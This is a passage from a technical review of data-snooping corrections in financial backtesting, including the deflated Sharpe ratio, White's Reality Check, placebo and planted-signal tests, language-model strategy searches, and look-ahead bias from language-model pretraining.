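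Despite its name, the deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability. It is the chance that the chosen model's measured Sharpe ratio would have been lower than it was if its true Sharpe ratio were only $S_0$. Users commonly require a value of at least 0.95.

Suppose the best of 100 models has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over ten years of monthly returns. Per month, $S$ is 0.346 and $S_0$ is 0.231. With normal returns, the fraction is 0.115 × 10.9 / 1.03 = 1.22, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.89. The model fails, although a researcher who ignored the other 99 trials would find a t-statistic of about 3.7. If the returns have a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, as a strategy with occasional crashes might, the deflated ratio drops to 0.85.

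With ten years of normally distributed monthly returns, a model needs an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.53 to pass if it was the only one tried, 1.34 if it was the best of 100, and 1.58 if it was the best of 1,000.

### White's Reality Check

The formula for the best of $N$ assumes that the trials are unrelated. In practice most trials are variations on one another, such as the same network with three or four layers. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, found a way around this that uses the returns of all the trials. The null hypothesis is that even the best model is no better than a benchmark, such as holding cash. The test has five steps:

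1. For each model and each day of the test period, record how far the model beat or trailed the benchmark.
2. Average these differences for each model, take the largest average, and multiply it by the square root of the number of days. Call the result $V$.
3. Create an artificial history by drawing days at random from the test period, with replacement and in blocks of consecutive days. Use the same days for every model.
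4. Recalculate each model's average in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one. Take the largest of these differences and scale it as in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the artificial maximum exceeds $V$.

The subtraction in step 4 removes whatever edge each model had, so the artificial maxima show how well the best of these models would do by luck alone. Drawing the same days for every model preserves the correlations between them. The returns of two nearly identical models rise and fall together in every artificial history, so adding the second hardly raises the maximum. Drawing days in blocks preserves some of the dependence between neighbouring days.

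White tried the Reality Check on daily returns of the S&P 500 from June 1991 to May 1994. White built every possible linear model that uses three of 29 chart-trading indicators, such as recent momentum, which gave 3,654 models. The best model predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for a forecast based on the average past return. Tested alone, it had a p-value of 0.0036. Its Reality Check p-value was 0.204, so a search of this kind would produce a model this good by luck about one time in five.

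The older Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.0036 × 3,654, or about 13, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. Romano and Wolf (2003), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, explain that the method is so strict because it allows for the worst possible dependence between the tests. If all 3,654 models were identical, no correction would be needed.

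White also designed the test so that later researchers can extend a search without the returns of the earlier models. They need the current value of $V$, the artificial maxima and the settings that generated the random days, and they must know that the earlier trials took place.

### What Hansen, Romano and Wolf changed

White's test assumes under its null hypothesis that every model performs exactly as well as the benchmark, even models that clearly lost money. Adding many terrible models to the search can therefore raise the estimate of the best performance luck could produce, which can make a good model fail the test. In simulations, Sullivan and White found that the test was typically too conservative.

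Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem. It divides each model's average by its standard error, so a very volatile model no longer dominates the maximum. It also keeps the poor averages of models that did much worse than the benchmark instead of raising them to zero, which largely removes those models' influence.

White's test is enough for an economist who wants to know whether any mutual fund beats the S&P 500, but a financial adviser wants to know which funds do. Romano and Wolf rank the strategies and use the artificial histories to calculate a cutoff, which is how well the luckiest one would perform. Every strategy above this cutoff passes. They then remove those strategies and recalculate the cutoff for the rest, which is lower because the maximum is taken over fewer strategies. They repeat this until no more strategies pass.

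The procedure keeps the familywise error rate, the probability that at least one worthless strategy passes, at a chosen level such as 5%. The false discovery rate is a looser standard that measures the expected share of worthless strategies among those that pass. An adviser who can tolerate a few bad funds in a long list may prefer it because more good funds will also pass.

### A century of trading rules

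Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, applied the Reality Check to rules that buy or sell an index according to its recent prices. Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron had earlier tested 26 such rules on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986, all of which beat holding cash.

Sullivan and colleagues suspected that the 26 rules were known only because they had worked in the past. Over the decades, traders keep talking about the rules that happened to work and forget the others, so testing only a few well-known rules still gives results biased by the earlier search. To account for this, Sullivan and colleagues built a universe of 7,846 rules from five families, including moving averages, price filters and rules based on trading volume, and extended the data to 1996.

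Over the full century, the rule with the highest return bought when the index was above its five-day average and sold short when it was below. It earned 17.2% a year, compared with 4.3% for holding the index. The highest Sharpe ratio for any rule was 0.82, compared with 0.03 for the index. Both results had Reality Check p-values below 0.002, so luck in trying 7,846 rules was a very poor explanation for them.

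After 1986 the success ended. The five-day rule, which was the best at that point, earned 2.8% a year over the next ten years, with a p-value of 0.32 even before any correction. Sullivan and colleagues also tested all the rules on S&P 500 futures from 1984 to 1996, a market in which trading was cheap and selling short was easy:

| Best rule on S&P 500 futures, chosen by | p-value if tested alone | Reality Check p-value |
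|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Sharpe ratio | below 0.002 | 0.99 |

The rule with the highest average return earned almost 10% a year, and the best of 7,846 rules would do at least that well by luck nine times out of ten.

The two results are compatible. Sullivan and colleagues think the rules may have worked for decades and then stopped because trading became cheaper and markets more efficient. A correction for snooping can support the claim that a pattern was real in the sample, but it can't show how long the pattern will last.

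### Does a new predictor need a t-statistic of 3?

Researchers across the whole profession searched for the predictors published in academic journals, and nobody has a complete list of their trials. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, estimated how high a new factor's t-statistic should be, given the hundreds of factors tested since 1967 and an allowance for unpublished tests. They concluded that it should be above 3.0 and that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false."

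Among 1,000 worthless factors, about 46 would have a t-statistic above 2 in absolute value, and about three would have one above 3. With thirty years of data, raising the hurdle from 2 to 3 raises the required annual Sharpe ratio from 0.37 to 0.55. With ten years, a t-statistic of 3 requires a Sharpe ratio of 0.95.

A higher hurdle for new factors doesn't by itself show that most old ones are false. A factor with a t-statistic of 2.5 fails the hurdle but may well be real. The false discovery rate depends on how many worthless factors researchers tried for each real one, and critics of Harvey and colleagues either estimate the false discovery rate differently or interpret the same estimates differently.

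Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, points out that Harvey and colleagues' own estimates of the false discovery rate suggest that most findings are true. Chen also estimated an upper limit on that rate from 205 published predictors, allowing for publication bias and correlations between predictors, and again concluded that most were likely true.

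Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, found that the returns of 156 published predictors vary too much for noise to explain. If the predictors were all flukes published because their t-statistics exceeded 2, only about 6% would have t-statistics above 3, and the results would bunch just above 2. After correction for publication bias, returns were only 12% lower than in the original samples, consistent with McLean and Pontiff's estimate that luck can explain a reduction of at most 26%.

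Chen and Zimmermann also calculate that a hurdle of 1.8 is enough among predictors that can survive journal review. This conflicts less with a hurdle of 3 than it seems to, because the right hurdle depends on where a predictor comes from. Predictors that have passed review are a better pool than the output of a program that has tried thousands of combinations, so a researcher who has run a large machine-learning search can't use the 1.8 hurdle.

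In 2023, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen agreed with Chen. According to Nikolopoulos's summary, they concluded that factor research holds up well inside and outside the original samples when researchers use suitable benchmarks and account for the dependence between factors.

Returns after the original samples also support the optimists. The published predictors that Chen and colleagues followed kept 53% of their original return, whereas worthless predictors would on average keep nothing. If every real predictor had kept its full return, about 47% of the predictors would have been flukes. Traders have surely competed away some of the real returns, so the share of flukes is probably well below 47%. A predictor counts as real here if its average return was above zero, even if only slightly.

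### Does the winner keep winning?

The probability of backtest overfitting, which Bailey, López de Prado and co-authors designed, measures the search instead of the winning model.

The calculation needs the returns of every trial in every period. The researcher cuts the history into an even number of blocks, uses half of them to pick the best trial, and ranks that trial on the other half. The researcher then repeats this for every possible way of choosing half the blocks and counts how often the pick falls below the median. Sixteen blocks allow 12,870 splits. A small example has four blocks and three trials, with these returns in per cent:

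| Trial | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | −6 | −8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | −5 | −4 | 8 | 7 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks. If the researcher picks on blocks 1 and 2, A wins with 16% and then comes last on blocks 3 and 4. If the researcher picks on blocks 3 and 4, C wins and then comes last on blocks 1 and 2. In the other four splits, the winner finishes first or second on the remaining blocks. The winner falls below the median in two of six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 33%. (A real application would rank the trials by Sharpe ratio.)

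If all trials are worthless and unrelated, the one that wins on half of the data is equally likely to finish anywhere on the other half, so its probability of ranking below the median there is about 50%. A hundred small variations on one excellent strategy would also give about 50%, because their rankings would change at random, even though any of them would be a good choice. The probability measures whether picking the winner was better than picking a trial at random, not whether the winner makes money.

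### Missing, correlated and combined trials

All these methods require knowing what the researcher tried. Nikolopoulos notes that the tests of White and Hansen assume a known number of trials, although in machine learning the number is often hidden inside an adaptive search. A researcher who tried 1,000 models over ten years of data but remembers only ten will compare the best model's Sharpe ratio with 0.50 instead of the correct benchmark, 1.03. Calculating the probability of backtest overfitting also requires the returns of the discarded trials.

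Correlated trials cause the opposite error, since counting each one separately makes the correction too harsh. The usual remedy for the deflated Sharpe ratio is to replace $N$ with an effective number of independent trials. Nikolopoulos uses

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the results of trials $i$ and $j$. For 100 trials with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, this gives 3.9.

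That number is too small for estimating the best result. With a correlation of 0.5, half the variance in each result is common to all trials and half is independent. The best of the 100 trials then has an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.80 × √0.5 = 0.57 over ten years, about the same as the best of 16 unrelated trials. Four unrelated trials would give only 0.33. Nikolopoulos acknowledges that the formula doesn't suit every pattern of correlation. The Reality Check avoids the problem because it uses the actual returns.

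Combining signals can defeat the correction. The mix of ten flukes that passed a walk-forward test had a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over forty years, which is a t-statistic of 6.3. A search through about 440 worthless signals should turn up ten such flukes, but the best single signal should reach a t-statistic of only about 3.0, so the mix easily passes the corrected test. The correction accounts for the 440 trials but not for the researcher then building the mix from the winners.

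Corrections strict enough to reject flukes also reject many real strategies. Suppose a researcher runs 100 trials on ten years of data and finds a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.8, which is better than the stock market's. The strategy needs a measured ratio of at least 1.34 to reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95, and that will happen only about one time in twenty. A strategy with a true ratio of 1.2 passes about one time in three. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is worthless, and the only reliable way to fix this is to use more years of data.

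Santoni and colleagues tested the deflated Sharpe ratio in simulated markets, where they knew which strategies were real. In their main setting, it ranked a real strategy above a worthless one 98.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for their own score, which combines it with four other checks. In real markets, using an analysis fixed in advance, they found no relationship between the combined score and later performance (a rank correlation of 0.013). Few of the strategies in that test had any real edge, so it was unlikely to find a relationship, but the evidence for the combined score still rests on simulations.

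### Leakage passes every one of these tests

None of these corrections detects look-ahead leakage, because they only assess whether luck could explain a result. The centred seven-day average produced a Sharpe ratio of about 5 on pure noise, while the best of 10,000 leak-free models with no predictive power would be expected to show 1.22 over ten years. The leaked result would therefore have a deflated Sharpe ratio of practically 1 and a Reality Check p-value of practically zero. If only one trial contained the leak, that trial would rank first in every half of the data, and the probability of backtest overfitting would be zero.

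The study of trading rules contains a milder case. Sullivan and colleagues let each rule calculate its signal from the Dow's closing value and trade at that same value. If some shares in the index had not traded for a while, the close would partly reflect old prices, and part of the next day's move would be a delayed adjustment that nobody could have captured. When they postponed each trade by a day, the best annual return fell from 17.2% to 7.8%. The best Sharpe ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.34, and its Reality Check p-value rose from below 0.002 to 0.26. Part of the drop may reflect real signals that fade within a day, but the original test did not reveal that the result depended on the timing.

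The corrections take the recorded returns as given, so they miss bookkeeping errors as well. Yin and colleagues found that Backtrader, a widely used backtesting program, by default divides the commission rate the user enters by 100. A strategy that trades often could therefore pass every snooping test because its recorded returns leave out almost all of its commission costs.

Leakage also makes snooping worse. According to Nikolopoulos, a search across models selects those that benefit most from contaminated data, just as training puts weight on a contaminated predictor.

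## How is snooping tested when a machine does the searching?

A study that trains neural networks rarely has the complete list of trials that snooping corrections need. Researchers can instead run the whole search on data that contain no signal and count how often it finds one. They can also plant a known signal and count how often it passes their checks.

### Where trials hide

A choice counts as a trial on the test period if somebody saw a test result before making it. Using the validation years to choose the number of layers or the strength of the penalty is harmless.

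Picking the best of several random seeds is a form of snooping that is easy to overlook. A seed fixes a program's random choices, such as a network's starting weights, so the same design gives different results with different seeds. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eleven models to rank 2,000 Tokyo stocks, each with five seeds. The seed decided only which 60,000 of about 190,000 examples a model was trained on. In test blocks of 125 days, the best and worst seeds of the same model differed by up to 4.39 in annual Sharpe ratio. Over all 500 test days, the transformer's Sharpe ratio had a standard deviation of 0.31 across seeds. The best of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who reported only the transformer's best seed would overstate its Sharpe ratio by about 0.36 on average.

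The choice of when to stop training can also introduce snooping. A network learns in passes through the data, called epochs, and each epoch leaves a slightly different model. A researcher who keeps the epoch that did best in the test years is using test data to choose among perhaps thirty models. Stopping when the validation error no longer improves avoids this.

Portfolio rules add trials after training has finished. Nikolopoulos simulated 1,000 worthless forecasts with a correlation of 0.9, which made them equivalent to 1.24 independent trials. When the strategies traded only on strong forecasts, they were equivalent to as many as 3.34 independent trials, and the average best t-statistic rose from 1.82 to 2.63. Data handling matters too, and Zhu and Cai count the reporting delay, the treatment of tiny companies, the weighting and the last year of the sample as parts of the model.

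Many studies use the same test period. Barendse and Cheng test on 1987 to 2021, which shares 360 of its 420 months with the test period of Gu and colleagues, and they keep the earlier networks' widths and depths. This makes the studies comparable, but anyone who now starts with four hidden layers because NN4 did best is making a choice based partly on the test returns.

### 1,056 versions of one study

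Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024), in *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns*, measured how much design choices matter. They identified seven that differ across published studies and trained a model for every combination, 1,056 in all. They trained each model on the same 207 published predictors of US stock returns and judged it by a long-short decile portfolio.

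The average return ranged from 0.13% to 1.98% a month and the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.08 to 1.82. One dollar invested in 1987 would have become $0.94 with the worst design and $2,652 with the best by the end of 2021. Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* lists the two designs:

| Choice | Best design | Worst design |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Average of all non-linear methods | Random forest |
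| Return to forecast | Relative to the market | Adjusted for the stock's market risk |
| Predictors not yet published | Included | Excluded |
| Preselection of predictors | No | Yes |
| Training window | Expanding | Rolling |
| Smallest companies in training | Excluded | Included |

The seventh choice, whether to transform the target return, was the same in both.

The non-standard error is the variation that comes from researchers' choices. Here it was 1.59 times the ordinary standard error, which measures only sampling variation. If the two are independent, a margin of error that accounts for both is nearly twice as wide as the one a paper with a single design would report.

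Luck alone does not explain the best design's performance, because the best of 1,056 unrelated, worthless models should reach a Sharpe ratio of only about 0.55 over 35 years. Specific design choices also explain some of the spread in returns. Excluding predictors that had not yet been published lowered the return by 0.52 percentage points a month, close to the 0.46 points that Azevedo and colleagues found. An expanding window added 0.20 points over a rolling one. The effect of the algorithm, the focus of most papers, depended on the other choices, and non-linear models clearly beat ordinary regression only under certain designs, such as an expanding window.

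A researcher who sees results from several of these designs and reports the highest is snooping. A second team found a similar spread in results across 1,152 strategies that differed in weighting, size filters and other choices, according to Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios*. The spread stayed large even after the team fixed some of the most influential choices.

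### Running the same study twice

An earlier preprint gave Chen, Zhang and colleagues another reason to distrust single results. It reported that, over 22 trading days, a network with a quantum layer (a small calculation designed for quantum computers, simulated here on ordinary ones) had a Sharpe ratio 72% above that of the best conventional model. When they scored the same predictions over 241 days, the quantum model still ranked first, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.80, but the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 3.79. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.54, below the usual threshold of 0.95. They also found that the original code had adjusted prices for stock splits in the wrong direction, which created false daily returns of up to 2,300%.

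Their new study compares the network with the quantum layer trained, with the layer frozen at its random starting values, and with no quantum layer at all. They ran all the network models in September 2026, found that they had not saved the exact code, and ran them again in November. For a given seed and test block, results from the two runs had a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.82. A model's overall Sharpe ratio changed by up to 0.25 on the Tokyo test, 0.73 on a US test and 1.66 on a final test of 135 days. The transformer came first on that final test in one run and sixth in the other.

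In both runs and both markets, the versions with trained and frozen quantum layers had Sharpe ratios equivalent to within 0.03. On the Tokyo test the ratios differed by 0.008, although the 95% interval for each spanned more than two units. The two versions share their seeds, training examples and most of their weights, so nearly all the noise cancels when one ratio is subtracted from the other. Training the quantum layer therefore added nothing measurable, and a comparison of two separately trained networks could not have shown this.

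They also published a list of the changes they made after seeing results. They added models, corrected statistical tests, and opened the final "locked" test three times. Few studies give readers this much information for judging snooping.

### Searching data that contain nothing

A placebo test replaces the market data with unpredictable artificial data and reruns the entire search, from building the features to choosing the final strategy. If the search finds a profitable strategy much more often than chance allows, some part of it is producing false positives. Researchers don't have to count the trials, because the rerun repeats every automatic trial on the artificial data.

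Nikolopoulos proposes testing the search on five artificial markets. Four have returns that the past can't predict: pure noise, noise that switches between calm and turbulent periods, noise with more gradual changes in volatility, and returns driven by one common factor. The fifth imitates bid-ask bounce. Its recorded prices alternate between what buyers pay and what sellers receive, so they seem to reverse from day to day, although no trader could profit from the reversals. The researcher runs the search many times on each market and rejects the pipeline if its strategy is too successful in the later, walk-forward years.

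If a pipeline passes, the researcher runs it on real data and subtracts the winning strategy's t-statistic in the later years from its t-statistic in the years used for the search. A gap larger than 99% of the gaps found on pure noise is a sign of heavy overfitting.

Nikolopoulos tested the procedure on strategies with known faults, with 1,000 simulations each. A strategy "succeeds" if its t-statistic exceeds 1.96 in either direction, which luck should produce about 5% of the time:

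| Strategy | Pure noise, search years | Pure noise, later years | Bid-ask bounce, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random signal | 6.0% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Best of 100 random signals | 99.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Bet against yesterday's move | 5.6% | 4.1% | 100% |
| Uses tomorrow's return | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The search through 100 signals nearly always finds something "significant" in the years it searched, but in later years it rarely finds more than chance would. Searching ten signals produces a false success 40% of the time, and searching fifty produces one 92% of the time. The later years are a fair test only if the researcher looks at them once. A researcher who ran ten separate searches on noise and reported the best later result would again have a false success about 40% of the time.

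The placebo also measures the rate of false successes directly, which avoids errors in estimating the number of effective trials. Nikolopoulos tuned boosted trees over 400 settings, equivalent to 2.9 independent trials under the formula for effective trials. Three independent trials on noise should produce a false success about 14% of the time, but this search produced a false success in 88% of the simulations.

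The study's abstract concludes that many apparent findings are artefacts, but its real-data examples support this less strongly. A deep network that traded an S&P 500 fund had no significant alpha, so there was little to disprove. A simple regression on 25 stock portfolios kept most of its significance after adjustment for common factors. In a volatility forecast, random cross-validation and a walk-forward test gave almost the same accuracy.

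These artificial markets contain a single return series, while a neural pricing model needs thousands of stocks with characteristics. One way to adapt the test is to shuffle each month's returns among the stocks, which keeps the market's overall movement but breaks the link to the characteristics. The shuffling has to happen before the pipeline calculates any feature from returns. If the researcher shuffles only the returns to be forecast, a feature that contains next month's real return no longer matches its target, so the placebo test misses the leak.

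A placebo test with artificial returns can't reproduce a researcher's decisions, such as abandoning an idea after a bad result. It also can't detect hindsight in the list of predictors, because no one could have learned from the artificial returns before choosing the predictors.

### Planting a known signal

Many automated pipelines use gates, which are rules that a strategy must satisfy before the system accepts it. A high rejection rate alone doesn't show that a gate is rigorous, because rejecting strategies at random could produce the same rate. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) tests whether gates do better than random rejection.

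Zheng created 40 candidate strategies, gave five of them a real average profit, and used 322 days for selection. The simplest rule picks the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio. A second rule picks the best candidate that passes four checks: profits in at least three of four sub-periods, profits without the five best days, a minimum sample size, and a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. If no candidate passes, it picks none. A third rule accepts the simplest rule's pick at random, about as often as the second rule accepts a candidate. The checks are informative only if the second rule makes fewer mistakes than the third.

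In the version of the test built on returns from 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds, the results were as follows. The second column converts Zheng's signal strengths into annual Sharpe ratios relative to the market:

| Expected t-statistic of a real signal | Its true Sharpe ratio | Highest ratio is a worthless strategy | Gates accept something | Share of accepted that are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
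| 1.00 | 0.88 | 38.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 1.51 | 1.34 | 18.8% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| 2.51 | 2.22 | 2.0% | 38.7% | 0% |
| 4.00 | 3.54 | 0.3% | 98.2% | 0% |

The gates prevent mistakes on weak signals by accepting almost nothing. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.34 would be excellent, but with little more than a year of data the gates accepted one in only about 7% of runs. The simplest rule almost never makes mistakes when signals are strong, so in that case the gates only delay good strategies or miss them.

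The comparison with random acceptance shows that the gates contain some information. In a second test, with independent candidates and an expected t-statistic of 1.44, the simplest rule was wrong 24% of the time and random acceptance 20%, while the gates were never wrong. For the weakest signals in this test, however, 40% of the strategies the gates accepted were worthless, although Zheng writes that gates reduce the error to zero when signals are weak. The 40% figure is based on fewer than ten accepted strategies.

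Zheng at first mistakenly applied the gates to each strategy's total return, which includes the market's rises and falls. The gates then rejected every candidate, even real signals with an expected t-statistic of 4. The market's daily volatility was about 2.1%, compared with 0.7% for the strategies' own returns, so it cut the measured t-statistics to about a third. Measuring returns relative to the market fixed the problem. The fault was not visible in the output, because a search with no good candidates would also end with every candidate rejected. A researcher can catch it by planting a strong signal and checking that it passes. The problem matters most for long-only portfolios like those of Zhang and colleagues, since a long-short portfolio already cancels much of the market's movement.

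The planted profits are constant, and one candidate in eight is real. In actual markets, signals fade, and a large automated search is likely to have a much smaller share of real candidates, which would raise the simplest rule's error rate.

### When a language model does the searching

A language-model agent can propose and backtest a hundred strategies in an hour, reading each result before proposing the next. It tries far more strategies than a human researcher but, unlike one, can record every trial. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, uses that record to correct for snooping during the search instead of afterwards.

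The program records the Sharpe ratio of every strategy it backtests. After each backtest, it calculates the highest ratio expected from luck alone across the trials so far, which is the benchmark used in the deflated Sharpe ratio. It accepts a new strategy only if the strategy beats both this benchmark and the previous best. When the search ends, the program checks the winner again against the full record and reports no certifiable discovery if the winner fails.

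Gençay ran 53 searches of up to about 100 strategies each with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly on 453 US stocks. The agents saw results for 2017 to 2021, and Gençay judged the chosen strategies on 2022 to 2025. All 16 searches without the bar reported a strategy. On the US stocks, the median Sharpe ratio of these strategies in the later years was −0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.38 for Claude. Of the 37 searches with the bar, 36 reported no discovery. The one accepted strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 in the later years, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Every strategy in the study had an interval that included zero.

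The bar therefore changed what the agents reported but did not help them find better strategies. This experiment alone can't show how well the bar recognises real strategies, because Gençay planted no signals, and a rule that rejected every strategy would have done almost as well. Four years of returns also give a standard error of about 0.5 for the Sharpe ratio, so the later test would miss most real strategies with a ratio below 1.

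The trials are hard to count, even with a ledger. Many of the agents' ideas were near-copies of earlier ones, and 100 strategies contained only six to eight independent series of returns. The threshold counts all 100, which makes it stricter than if it counted only the independent ones. But the ledger leaves out strategies that other people tried before the model read about them. The model may also have read about the later years, in which case they are not new to it.

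A search that can adjust to a performance threshold can meet it without finding a real edge. Gençay built in safeguards but relied mainly on later returns, which the search could not influence. Santoni and colleagues likewise consider their own robustness score informative only if the search did not optimize for it.

Some researchers nevertheless design the goal of the search to discourage overfitting. *The GT-Score* (Sheppert, 2026) scores each setting of a trading rule by its profit, its consistency, its losses and how clearly it beats the market. In nine walk-forward tests on 50 large US companies, the rules chosen this way earned 50.7% in the training periods, compared with 95% to 101% for rules chosen by profit or the Sharpe ratio. In the periods that followed, they earned 18.5%, compared with 17.1% to 19.0%, so the score made the backtest less exaggerated but did not improve later returns.

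### Which checks are practical?

The easiest checks are logging every trial, averaging over several seeds and reporting the results of other defensible designs, and they reject no real signals. Logging an automated search takes almost no extra work. A single search by Gençay cost about $2 to $7. A rule that stopped the search once the best strategy had been below the bar for three trials in a row reached the same outcome after eight or nine trials instead of a hundred.

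A placebo test takes more computing, though a single run is enough to expose a leak that produces a Sharpe ratio of 5. To test the real result at the 5% level, a researcher needs nineteen placebo runs, because a worthless search has one chance in twenty of beating all nineteen. The transformer of Kelly and colleagues needs 6,590 rounds of training for one backtest, so nineteen placebos would take about 125,000. A model refit once a year needs about a twelfth as many, which is feasible for most networks of the size that Gu and colleagues used.

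Gates miss more real signals than any other check, so they make sense mainly when acting on a false strategy would cost far more than missing a real one. Requiring success in later years also misses signals that are rarely active. In simulations of ten years of daily data, Nikolopoulos planted a pattern that appeared only after large price moves. When moves of one standard deviation triggered the pattern, the test detected a fairly weak version 64% of the time. When the trigger was three standard deviations, the test detected even the strongest version only 6.5% of the time, hardly more than chance. The later period contained only about three such days.

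Reserving an untouched test period has no drawback until someone uses it, but a short period can't do much to distinguish skill from luck. In the quantum study's 135-day final test, the best of 55 configurations with no skill would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 2.12 by chance, while the best model tested reached 1.83.

Few published studies seem to run any of these tests, although nobody appears to have counted how many do across neural asset pricing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues searched 2,107 records and found no quantum-model study that reported a deflated Sharpe ratio, a probability of backtest overfitting, a correction for multiple tests or a leakage audit. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach compared eight machine-learning studies of stock returns and noted that such studies typically settle on one set of design choices.

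## Can a language model be backtested on years it has read about?

Reserving a test period gives no protection if the model was trained on text about that period. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text that end at a cutoff date. This stage is called pretraining. Researchers then use the model to make forecasts. They might show it a headline from July 2020, ask whether the news is good or bad for the share price, and trade on the answer.

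Even if the prompt contains nothing from after July 2020, a model with a training cutoff of December 2023 has learned from three more years of articles, some of which describe how the share performed afterwards. That information is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that pretraining adjusts.

The usual safeguards against look-ahead leakage do not stop a language model from using what it learned about the test years in training. A walk-forward test controls which data the researcher uses for fitting, but someone else has already trained the language model on text that covers the test years. Most chatbots have a causal mask, which hides later words in the same text but not what the model learned from other texts. The pipeline would also pass the perturbation test, because changing later prices in the data file does not change what the model learned in training.

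*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives an example involving Kodak. On 28 July 2020, the company announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by roughly 318% the next day. When the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date of 29 July 2020, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

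### Remembered outcomes and later knowledge

A model can also benefit from hindsight without remembering any particular return. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text written by then might label the article optimistic, while one also trained on text about the 2008 crisis might label it negative.

One suggested test is to ask whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened afterwards. Hindsight would not change a reported profit figure copied from a document, so a researcher can usually use a modern model for that task. It could change a judgment of sentiment, a choice of which risks are important, or a forecast.

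Hiding Kodak's name may stop a model from recalling the company's share price, but it does not remove information about the 2008 collapse in mortgage lending that the model learned in training.

### How much do the models remember?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023, for economic figures and share prices. In the basic version of the test, the prompt gave only the name of the series and the date. They compared the answers for 1990 to September 2023 with those for later dates:

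| GPT-4o's answers | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500 daily direction, share correct | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Largest fifth of stocks, monthly direction correct | 61.1% | 46.4% |
| Smallest fifth of stocks, monthly direction correct | 42.7% | 29.7% |

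A strategy that predicted the index's daily direction correctly 80.6% of the time, with gains and losses of equal size, would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 12. After the cutoff, the model's answers about the index are no better than a coin toss.

The model has memorized large companies far better than small ones, and recent years better than distant ones. It got 79.5% of monthly directions right for the largest fifth of stocks from 2014 onwards, and about half for the smallest fifth. Excluding tiny companies, the usual advice for backtests, removes much of the unrealistic profit of an ordinary machine-learning strategy but leaves the stocks that a language model has memorized best.

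Memory also affects embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took embeddings of unfinished sentences, such as one that breaks off just before the GDP growth rate for a given quarter, and found that the embeddings helped predict inflation and unemployment. A numerical forecasting model pretrained on price histories would have the problem more directly, because its training data would include the test returns themselves.

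Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that forecasts for years before the cutoff can't be interpreted, because a correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one from a lack of skill or from the model imitating an uninformed forecaster. They also point out that a memory test gives only a lower limit on how much the model has memorized, since a different prompt might bring out more. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, are less pessimistic and argue that economists can manage the leakage by choosing the model and research design carefully.

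### Does accuracy rise with recall?

Gao and colleagues tried to measure how much memory contributes to a forecast. They collected 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 US companies from 2012 to 2023 and sent Llama-3.3-70B two separate prompts for each headline.

The first prompt contains the headline and asks whether the news is good, bad or neutral for the share price, which gives a signal of +1, −1 or 0. The second contains only the company and the next trading day. It asks whether the share went up or down, and allows the answer "unknown". The researchers add the probabilities of "up" and "down" to get a recall score between 0 and 1. They then estimate

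$$r_{t+1} = a\,\text{signal} + b\,\text{recall} + c\,(\text{signal} \times \text{recall}) + \dots,$$

where the dots stand for company and date effects and the error. If $c$ is positive, the headline signal works better when the model seems to know the answer already.

The interaction between the signal and the recall score was positive, with a t-statistic of 3.64. One step in the signal, such as from neutral to good, predicted a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when the recall score was 0, and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. Without the recall terms, the average effect was 0.21 points, so about a third of the measured effect is associated with recall. Gao and colleagues report that a rise of one standard deviation in the recall score adds 32% of the average effect. When they used transcripts of earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending, the same rise added 12%.

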